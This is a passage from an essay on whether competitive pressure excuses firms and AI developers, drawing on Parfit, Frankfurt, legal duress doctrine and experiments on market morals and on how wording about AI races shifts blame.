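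Derek Parfit discussed this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made him worse off, given what the other did. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own. He counted only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that the group would not include everybody. It includes the two gunmen but not a passer-by. By the same test, the five firms belong to the group that caused the harm.

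The firms' excuse is also circular if each went ahead only because it expected the others to. Each firm's prediction was correct because the others had made the same prediction about it. The obvious remedy is to find out whether the others would hold back too. A firm that never asked, or that refused inspections, gave its rivals reason to go ahead, so it can't treat their behavior as a fact beyond its influence.

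Parfit's test works less well when the other firms are only waiting to act. Suppose one firm releases the system and four others are ready to do so. All five would have had to hold back to prevent the harm, so the smallest group that could have prevented it includes four firms that released nothing. It would be odd to blame those four for harm they would have caused but did not. It is better here to judge each firm by what it actually did. The firm that released the system caused the harm even though others were ready to release it, just as a hired killer is still a murderer if his client had a second killer on call.

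### Blame when there was no alternative

Directors sometimes make the stronger claim that their own decision, and not just the harm, was bound to happen. They might say that if they had voted to keep the reviewers, the owners would have called an emergency meeting and forced them to change the vote.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that being unable to do otherwise need not excuse someone. He imagined that Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will take control of him if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he acted exactly as he would have if Black had not existed, so Frankfurt thought we could hold him fully responsible.

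Frankfurt concluded that a lack of alternatives excuses people only if it is why they acted. The insurer's directors therefore have some excuse if they wanted to keep the reviewers, argued for it and gave way only when the owners threatened to overrule them. If they were glad to save the money, they don't have that excuse, even though the owners would have overruled any objection. The minutes of the meeting may show why they agreed.

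Philosophers still dispute the example. Some object that if Jones's decision was not determined in advance, Black could not have had a certain sign of what he would do, so Jones kept at least the chance of deciding otherwise. If earlier causes did determine the decision, people who think determinism rules out blame will not agree that Jones is to blame. Competition seldom raises this difficulty, because rivals only make one of a board's options expensive and do not control its vote. An excuse based on expense needs a different test.

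### Danger, lost profit and common practice

The law excuses people who give in to some kinds of pressure. A bank clerk who opens the safe with a gun at her head has the defence of duress. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, limits the defence to people who faced unlawful force, or the threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. A threat to somebody's income doesn't qualify. Contract law recognises "economic duress", but this too requires an improper threat, and offering customers a lower price than a competitor does isn't one.

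Moral blame can be more flexible than the law. It depends on how much a person would have had to sacrifice by refusing to take part, and how much harm refusing would have prevented. A claims handler who would lose her home if she resigned has a better excuse than a director who would lose a bonus, even if both helped to wrongly deny the same claims. Aristotle observed that no one willingly throws cargo overboard in ordinary circumstances, but any sensible person would do it in a storm to save the crew. The insurer's board did roughly the reverse, protecting the company's assets by putting other people in danger.

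A firm that gives in to competition to avoid bankruptcy is harder to judge than one that does so to avoid a lower profit. Bankruptcy can put employees out of work and leave policyholders without cover, so directors who feared it were not thinking only of themselves. But many firms that cite competition as an excuse mean that they would fall in the rankings. We can reasonably ask a firm to accept the disappointment of coming eighth with a steady profit if the alternative is harming its customers.

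States can have a stronger excuse than firms, because refusing to arm may expose their citizens to conquest. Hendrycks's imagined military leaders, who expect almost certain defeat if they don't automate their weapons, are much closer to acting under duress than any insurer is. They still have to show that the threat is real and that they looked for a treaty or a safer defence.

People can also lose the plea of duress through their own earlier conduct. The Model Penal Code denies it to anyone who recklessly put himself in a situation where threats were likely. Someone who joins a violent gang can't easily claim later that the gang frightened him into a robbery. By analogy, if founders predicted a dangerous race and entered it anyway, they have a weaker excuse for cutting corners under its pressure than a firm that was caught up in the race unexpectedly. Careful founders may have had a good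 reason to enter, but then their defense must rest on that reason rather than on the pressure.

Firms often add that they did only what everyone in the industry was doing. An American appeals court considered this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter, as other tugs that received the reports did. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios.

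Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He thought that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device. Some precautions are so important, he wrote, that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The insurer's directors therefore can't defend themselves merely by showing that their rivals had dropped review first.

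The precaution in that case was cheap and reliable, so the judgment doesn't settle what a firm owes when care is expensive. Hand suggested a rough test for this in a 1947 case about a barge. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose review costs the insurer $2 million a year and prevents a 20 per cent chance of a $30 million loss to patients. B is then $2 million and P × L is $6 million, so dropping review is careless under this test.

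Courts should not add the profit lost when customers leave to B, even though the directors would pass the test if that loss came to $5 million and raised the burden to $7 million. Customers leave only because other insurers have dropped review. If courts counted this loss, an industry could lower the standard of care for all its members by being careless together, and Hand said in 1932 that an industry may never set its own tests. Competitive losses may reduce how harshly we judge the directors, but they are a poor measure of what the directors owed the patients.

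### Do people act on the excuse?

Economists have tested whether ordinary people behave worse when someone else would do the harm anyway. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany money to let a laboratory mouse die. According to *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 45.9 per cent accepted €10 when they decided alone, and 75.9 per cent were willing to let a mouse die for that sum or less when they traded in a market.

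This finding became famous as evidence that markets erode morals, but the comparison was flawed because people decided once when alone and repeatedly in the market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main difference, added further versions of the experiment and concluded that repetition rather than the market had caused it.

Falk and colleagues isolated the replacement excuse more cleanly. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, most of them students. Some decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. The others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, each with eight mice. Each person who took the money got €10, but if even one did, all eight mice died. Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would have killed them as surplus, so the experiment saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards.

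Alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In groups, 58.6 per cent did, and every mouse in every group died. The increase fits a simple calculation. Count the value of €10 as 1, and let c be how bad a person thinks the deaths are on the same scale. If q is the chance that all seven others refuse, taking the money is worth 1 − c and refusing is worth −(1 − q)c. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if

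c ≤ 1/q

A person who thinks her refusal has a 25 per cent chance of saving the mice will refuse only if their deaths trouble her more than four times as much as losing €10. If she takes the money, she makes everyone else's refusal less likely to save the mice, and somebody slightly more scrupulous may take it too. The claim that one person's refusal makes little difference therefore becomes more accurate as more people use it as an excuse.

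Participants behaved roughly like this. They took the money more often when they thought it less likely that all the others would refuse. Yet 17.9 per cent of those who were certain they could not save the mice still refused, apparently because they would not take part whatever the result.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. The share who chose the €10 was 39.7 per cent among people deciding alone and 58.3 per cent in groups. When the groups played again, their share rose by another 12.5 points. When people chose one after another and could see that somebody had already destroyed the group's donation, about 95 per cent took the money. Glover would probably not blame them, because refusing would have helped nobody.

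People can use the replacement excuse sincerely. Participants in the charity groups overestimated their chance of making a difference, and uninvolved observers made much the same estimate. This suggests that participants didn't persuade themselves they were powerless in order to take the money. Sincerity makes the excuse less contemptible, but it doesn't make it any more valid.

In these experiments, nobody gained the profit that another person gave up. Ziegler and colleagues added this kind of competition. Five buyers and five sellers traded for money, and every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could make only one trade, so anyone who held back reduced the number of trades. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so others could make the trades that one person refused. The least profitable trades gave the two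 sides only a few cents to share. In the single-trade market, 16 per cent of participants tried to make such trades, compared with 83 per cent in the market where others could replace them.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the donations disappeared because the least scrupulous traders took over the market, as a selection account would suggest. They formed groups of people with similar, middling moral views, and the donations disappeared just as completely. People with ordinary scruples had stopped acting on them because they expected others to trade anyway, so the result did not depend on careless traders displacing careful ones. In another version, the researchers told some traders that many people had been active at the same point in an earlier session, and these traders became more active themselves.

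The traders had not changed their minds about right and wrong either, since participants afterwards rated trading as about equally inappropriate in every market. This matters for blame because someone who breaks a standard she still accepts can't say she didn't know better.

Other results suggest that a clear norm can hold people back. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, examines whether people excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else could do it if they declined. The 2017 version reports that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm condemned the act, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no such norm. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) more cautiously describe the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Ziegler and colleagues' traders had such a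 norm and mostly ignored it, so a norm evidently isn't always enough. It may matter whether people face the choice once or in a busy market where everyone can see the others trading.

The effect also looks smaller outside the starkest laboratory settings. In *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, Holzmann (2026) reports an experiment, run with Alexander Danzer, in which 2,414 German adults chose between cheaper products with higher carbon emissions and more expensive ones with lower emissions. Reading that someone else would otherwise consume the product raised the share choosing the more polluting option by 7.2 percentage points for a cotton shirt and 6.7 points for a flight, but had no clear effect for apples. The effect was not reliably larger than that of giving people the same background facts without the excuse.

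Observers may partly accept the excuse. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people how responsible craftspeople were for building a ship. Participants gave less credit to craftspeople the village could easily have replaced, such as one carpenter among four, than to those who were hard to replace. The experiments tested only credit for a good result, and people may also care about motives when they assign blame for a bad one.

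Students who gave up €10 lost far less than executives who might give up billions, so the experiments don't show how an AI company's board would decide. But they do show that believing others will act can change what people do even when no one threatens them with ruin, so bad conduct under competition is not in itself evidence of duress.

### A duty to change the rules

If the directors have even a partial excuse, patients may wonder who is supposed to put things right. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered an answer in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford near her work. Her landlord, the letting agents and her employer all treat her lawfully and decently enough, but she still faces homelessness because of how housing, wages and transport combine.

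Young called this structural injustice, and thought that looking for a culprit would not address the problem. The usual "liability model" of responsibility, as she called it, picks out those who did wrong and so tends to clear everyone else. Alongside it she proposed a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have followed the accepted rules and deserve no blame. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can usually meet it only by acting together.

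The duty varies with a person's or organization's position. Young suggested that people consider how much power they have over the structure, how much they gain from it, how strong their interest in change is, and how easily they can act with others. On this view, a customer who bought the cheapest health insurance has a small duty, perhaps to support a better law. A large insurer has a larger duty, because it can publish its error rates, bring other insurers together and ask the regulator to require review from all of them. The regulator has the largest duty, because it can change the rule itself.

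This gives us a way to test a firm's claim that it acts under pressure. A firm that truly dislikes what competition makes it do should welcome a rule that binds its rivals too. If it blames competition in public while its lobbyists oppose such a rule, it is helping to maintain the pressure it uses as an excuse. The AI companies that called for common limits in 2026 have so far supported them only in statements.

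Being replaceable may make people less willing to support such rules. In another of Holzmann's experiments, some participants shared a market with a second consumer who could buy whatever they left. When the revenue from a carbon price went into the general state budget, their support for it was about five percentage points lower than among people who had the market to themselves. Support was not significantly lower when the money went back to participants or to environmental projects. Firms might likewise accept a penalty for carelessness more readily if the proceeds paid for something they valued, such as shared safety research, but nobody has tested this.

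Young's critics think she was too reluctant to blame people. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the book, asked what happens when people neglect their forward-looking duty. If they did nothing about it last year, it seems we can now blame them. Otherwise they could go on neglecting it forever without ever being at fault. Young worried that blame makes people defensive and breaks up the alliances that reform needs. That is a reason to be careful about when we voice blame, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves it.

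Others object that shared responsibility is too vague to guide anyone. Robin Zheng argued in 2018 that people should start from the roles they already occupy, as parents, employees or managers, and push the limits of those roles. A claims manager might record every refusal she believes is wrong and report the total to the board. Maeve McKeown distinguishes three kinds of injustice: those no one is in a position to prevent, those powerful actors could end but don't, and those powerful actors deliberately preserve because they profit. She thinks we can blame the powerful for the last two.

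McKeown's distinction matters for AI because a few companies and governments have far more influence over it than Sandy's landlord has over the housing market. The distinction also means that the insurer's directors can't use the same excuse indefinitely. In the month of the vote, they could say that their rivals had left them little time. A year later, we would want to know whether they had told the regulator about the refused claims and what they had asked it to do.

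## Does the wording change whom people blame and what they do?

The insurer's patients will press the directors for answers only if they think the directors ended human review. Critics of evolutionary language expect patients to blame the directors less, and to demand less from the regulator, if they read that competition selected for unreviewed claims than if they read that the directors voted to end human review. Researchers can test both predictions on readers.

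A direct test would give some people an evolutionary account of AI, give others an account of the same events that names the companies, and compare their reactions. None of the experiments below does this. The closest ones vary either how humanlike an AI system sounds or whether a sentence mentions who acted, so the critics' claim about Darwinian language in particular is still a conjecture.

### Fires, crimes and speed limits

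In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) had more than 200 students read about a restaurant fire. A diner's napkin had caught a candle flame, and the fire did $1,500 of damage. Some students read that the diner had ignited the napkin, and others read that the napkin had ignited. On average, the first group wanted her to pay about $935 and the second group about $690.

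In a later experiment, nearly 600 people judged the singer Justin Timberlake, who had exposed Janet Jackson's breast during the 2004 Super Bowl show. Those who read that he tore her costume set fines 53 per cent higher than those who read that the costume tore. The wording made a difference even when people watched the video.

These results support the critics, since Hendrycks's sentence about oversight that "will be removed" leaves out the actor in much the same way. But participants in the first experiment all knew whose napkin it was, whereas Hendrycks's readers often can't tell which company he means. Readers might blame companies even less because they have no particular company to fine, or the wording might make no difference because they already have a company in mind.

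The two versions may also have given readers different information. A witness who says "she ignited the napkin" hints that she could have avoided it. This problem is greater with selection accounts, because they add the fact that the board faced pressure from rivals, which may properly count in its favour. If readers then blame the board less, the account hasn't necessarily misled them.

In *Do Scientific Theories Affect Men's Evaluations of Sex Crimes?*, Dar-Nimrod, Heine and colleagues (2011) tested evolutionary explanations themselves. Men who had read an evolutionary explanation of male sexual behaviour judged sex crimes less harshly than men who had read that society shapes such behaviour. Men choose neither their evolution nor their society, so readers don't always treat causes outside a man's control as equally good excuses. Perhaps they think an evolved urge is harder to resist than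 a learned habit. If so, writing "capitalism" instead of "Moloch", as Carrigan proposes, might affect blame even though neither word names a person.

The comparison with AI is loose, because the evolutionary explanation in that study concerned urges inside the offender, while Hendrycks describes selection acting on companies and software from outside. He doesn't claim that executives evolved to cut safety budgets.

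The evidence that metaphors change opinions is less consistent. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, described rising crime in an invented city. When the text called crime a beast, 71 per cent of readers proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54 per cent when it called crime a virus. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments that added a version without either metaphor. They found no difference between the versions, all of which made people favour enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had changed since their first study, and they found an effect again after updating their questions. Since the effect depends so much on how researchers measure it, it is probably small, and a single word such as "evolve" may do little to change a reader's view of AI.

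Calling something inevitable is a stronger claim than describing it with a metaphor, and people seem to react differently when told that something is certain rather than likely. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told people about plans for lower speed limits in cities. Compared with a control group, people viewed the new limits more favourably if they read that the limits would definitely take effect, and less favourably if they read that the limits probably would but might not.

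If people react to AI in the same way, the Mechanize essay could make readers like full automation more, while a warning that leaves some chance of avoiding the outcome, as Hendrycks's mostly does, could provoke resistance. But readers have less reason to believe a start-up's claims about the future of work than a government's announcement of a speed limit, because the government can enforce the limit.

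### Descriptions of AI

In the closest experiment on AI itself, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared humanlike descriptions of AI with plainer ones. This comparison included 718 Americans recruited online, who each read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products.

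Some of the edits resemble the changes that critics ask evolutionary writers to make. For example, the humanlike version describes recommendation systems as strongly influencing what people buy on Amazon, while the plainer version describes companies as using the systems to do this.

Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most to least responsible for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Across both technologies, these favoured the hypothesis that humanlike wording did not affect how much responsibility participants assigned to any of the three. For recommendation systems alone, where the edits mentioned the companies, they favoured no effect for developers and the AI, and were inconclusive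 for users.

This is evidence against the critics, but it doesn't address all of their concerns. Critics of evolutionary language worry that blame will move from the developer to the AI, and also that everyone will receive less blame. A ranking can show the first effect but not the second, because someone always ranks first, however little blame they receive. The fines in Fausey and Boroditsky's experiments could show an overall drop, because one person's fine could fall without anyone else's rising.

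Hou and colleagues also point out that an effect too small for them to detect could still matter when millions of people read about AI. Suppose evolutionary wording lowered support for a law from 50 to 45 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual standard of significance, a simple experiment would need this many people in each group:

7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

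About 360 people read each style of text in Hou and colleagues' study. An experiment with groups of that size would reliably detect a ten-point difference in such a vote but would often miss a five-point difference, which could decide a close referendum. An experiment can detect smaller differences if it asks people the same question before and after they read, as Hou and colleagues did for some topics.

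Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One line that Hou and colleagues quote from these articles comes from the introduction to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The line compares AI with nuclear weapons and doesn't mention selection. After reading the articles, participants viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if these views had changed than if they had stayed the same. But the results leaned towards no change in how responsible participants held users and developers.

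Warnings like Hendrycks's may therefore alarm readers without changing whom they blame. This part of the study had no comparison group, and participants judged different harms before and after reading, so its evidence is weaker than that from the comparison of wording.

Companies may escape blame even among people who have never read an evolutionary account. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, reports that when AI does harm, the public tends to blame the person using it rather than the companies that made it. In the institute's survey experiments, explaining how people choose the data, design the programs and interpret the results made participants less likely to think that AI can function without humans. This change in understanding may or may not lead people to blame anyone. The guide reports the direction of such changes but gives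 their size only in a supplement.

The FrameWorks Institute also warns against drawing too much attention to individuals. It recommends saying that AI "echoes" the biases in its data, but says people may then blame individual programmers for biases found throughout society. The rewritten sentence about executives who dismiss their checkers carries a similar risk.

The guide counts it as a success when a plain definition of AI calms people's fears of a takeover. Hendrycks would see the same result as a loss, because he thinks the danger is real. Researchers can measure whether a description changes people's fears, but they need other evidence to decide whether those fears are justified.

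What a warning is about may matter more than its grammar. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) had the least in every demographic group. Evolutionary accounts of AI usually end with people losing control, so their subject alone might leave readers passive.

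An experiment could separate these influences with four texts about the same catastrophe. Two would use evolutionary terms and two would not, and one text in each pair would name the companies. All four would describe the same pressure from rivals, so that no group learned a fact the others didn't. Readers could set a fine for one company and vote on a rule for the whole industry. Each comparison would put two groups on each side, so about 780 readers per text would be enough to detect the five-point drop.

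### Does talk of a race create one?

Words can also change what people expect of one another. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. About two-thirds of the students cooperated when the researchers called it the Community Game, compared with about one-third when they called it the Wall Street Game. Dormitory staff had picked out some of the students as especially likely to cooperate and others as especially unlikely, but these reputations barely predicted who cooperated.

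Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (*Social Framing Effects*, 2012) found a similar gap between a Community Game and a Stock Market Game. The gap disappeared when only one of the two players could choose freely, and when one player moved after the other. The researchers concluded that the game's name changes what players expect from each other rather than how much they want to cooperate.

This matters most for AI labs that would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. In the assurance game described earlier, a lab should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. If speeches about an unstoppable race lower its estimate of that chance from 60 to 40 per cent, it should race instead. Its rival then sees it racing and does the same, which produces the race the speeches predicted. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would change nothing because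 each lab would race anyway.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including careless safety work and a greater risk of conflict. They observed that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals. Race talk can thus be a result of a race as well as a cause of one. The students in Liberman's experiment had little besides the name of the game from which to predict their partners' behaviour, whereas governments can also look at a rival's budgets, chip purchases and data centres, so a slogan should affect their expectations less.

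A 2019 survey experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested arms-race messages on Americans. Some read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read articles, quoting either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, which warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The article quoting Musk reduced support for more investment in military AI by 27 per cent. The other messages had little effect.

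The experiment tested three messages on two policy questions, which gave it six chances to find an effect. If none of the messages worked and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about 26 per cent. The Hawking article carried a similar warning but didn't produce a similar result, which is another reason for caution. The experiment also couldn't isolate the effect of race talk, because everyone, including the comparison group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.

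Companies evidently think the story persuades people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

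The bill's fate doesn't show whether the slogan worked. California's legislators passed the bill despite the slogan. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were.

Transformer also describes two administrations that drew opposite conclusions from the race. Joe Biden's officials restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China down, while Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology and preferred Chinese AI systems to use American chips. Telling the story of a race therefore doesn't determine which policy a government adopts, but it may still make cooperation harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher on China, recalls a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just after the US government published an AI plan whose first line describes a race for global dominance. A Chinese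 participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April survey in which most American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Years of talk of an AI race had evidently not persuaded most of them to put winning first, though it may have persuaded some.

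### Senators and manifestos

Legislators have more influence over AI than most readers do, so even a small effect of wording on them could matter. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach argues that talk of inevitability had "a direct impact" on how US senators thought about regulation. She analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings, grouping statements by theme. Industry witnesses called AI unstoppable, and senators made similar remarks.

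The order of events doesn't fit this explanation very well. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", before William Dally of Nvidia made his remark about the genie at the third. Booker may have picked up the idea from the industry earlier, or both men may have used the same cliché independently. To show that the witnesses changed the senators' minds, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed beforehand. The senators also heard other views, since two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

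Senator Blumenthal thought a pause was unfeasible but still wanted regulation. He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and hardly any law enforcers. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop advanced AI to get a licence from an independent oversight body. He evidently thought that Congress couldn't stop AI but could control who built it and how. Congress didn't adopt the plan, and we can't tell from the hearings alone whether a belief in inevitability was one of the reasons.

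In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find determinism in three very different texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity and wants to halt its development. The investor Marc Andreessen celebrates technology and free markets as the only way to prosperity. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with marginalised communities, argues that AI will deepen existing inequalities unless researchers build it differently. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, each text presents the future as fixed unless society adopts the author's remedy, which narrows the range of policies governments consider.

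That is a broad definition of determinism. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die without an operation thinks the death can be prevented, and may be trying to persuade him to have the surgery. The first institute calls for an international "off switch" for AI development, and the second defends people's right to refuse harmful technology. Both assume that people can change the outcome. Oldenburg and Papyshev make a stronger objection when they say that such texts leave out moderate options, because readers who see only drastic options may not consider others.

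They acknowledge that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They also summarise a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which suggests that governments that call AI inevitable still have a lot of choice. Official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive, but the four countries set out on different paths of development.

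Texts can at least show who makes such claims and when. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The executives' views varied widely, but many combined promises of a utopian future with claims that progress is inevitable. Faith in technological solutions generally grew after ChatGPT launched. He deliberately makes no claims about how audiences reacted, because that would take different methods.

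Some audiences don't accept claims that AI is inevitable. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* collects cases in which people defied such claims. Because it covers only defiance, it can't show how many others heard the same claims and gave up.

### What evolutionary writers campaign for

People who use evolutionary language about AI can still hold companies responsible. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have let California's attorney general sue AI developers that broke its safety rules. The fund is the advocacy arm of the organisation that Hendrycks led when he published his Darwinian argument. The bill's sponsors evidently didn't think that competitive pressure should protect companies from such lawsuits. If evolutionary language stopped people from holding companies responsible, we might expect to see this first in those who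 use it most.

Max Tegmark's remarks about Moloch led Carrigan to complain that people were missing from the story. Tegmark has also called for binding safety standards for AI companies, so describing the race as a trap evidently did not stop him from wanting governments to regulate them.

But Hendrycks and Tegmark have thought about AI risk for years. Someone who has read only one article about natural selection and AI knows much less about the subject, and may be more easily swayed by what the article leaves out.
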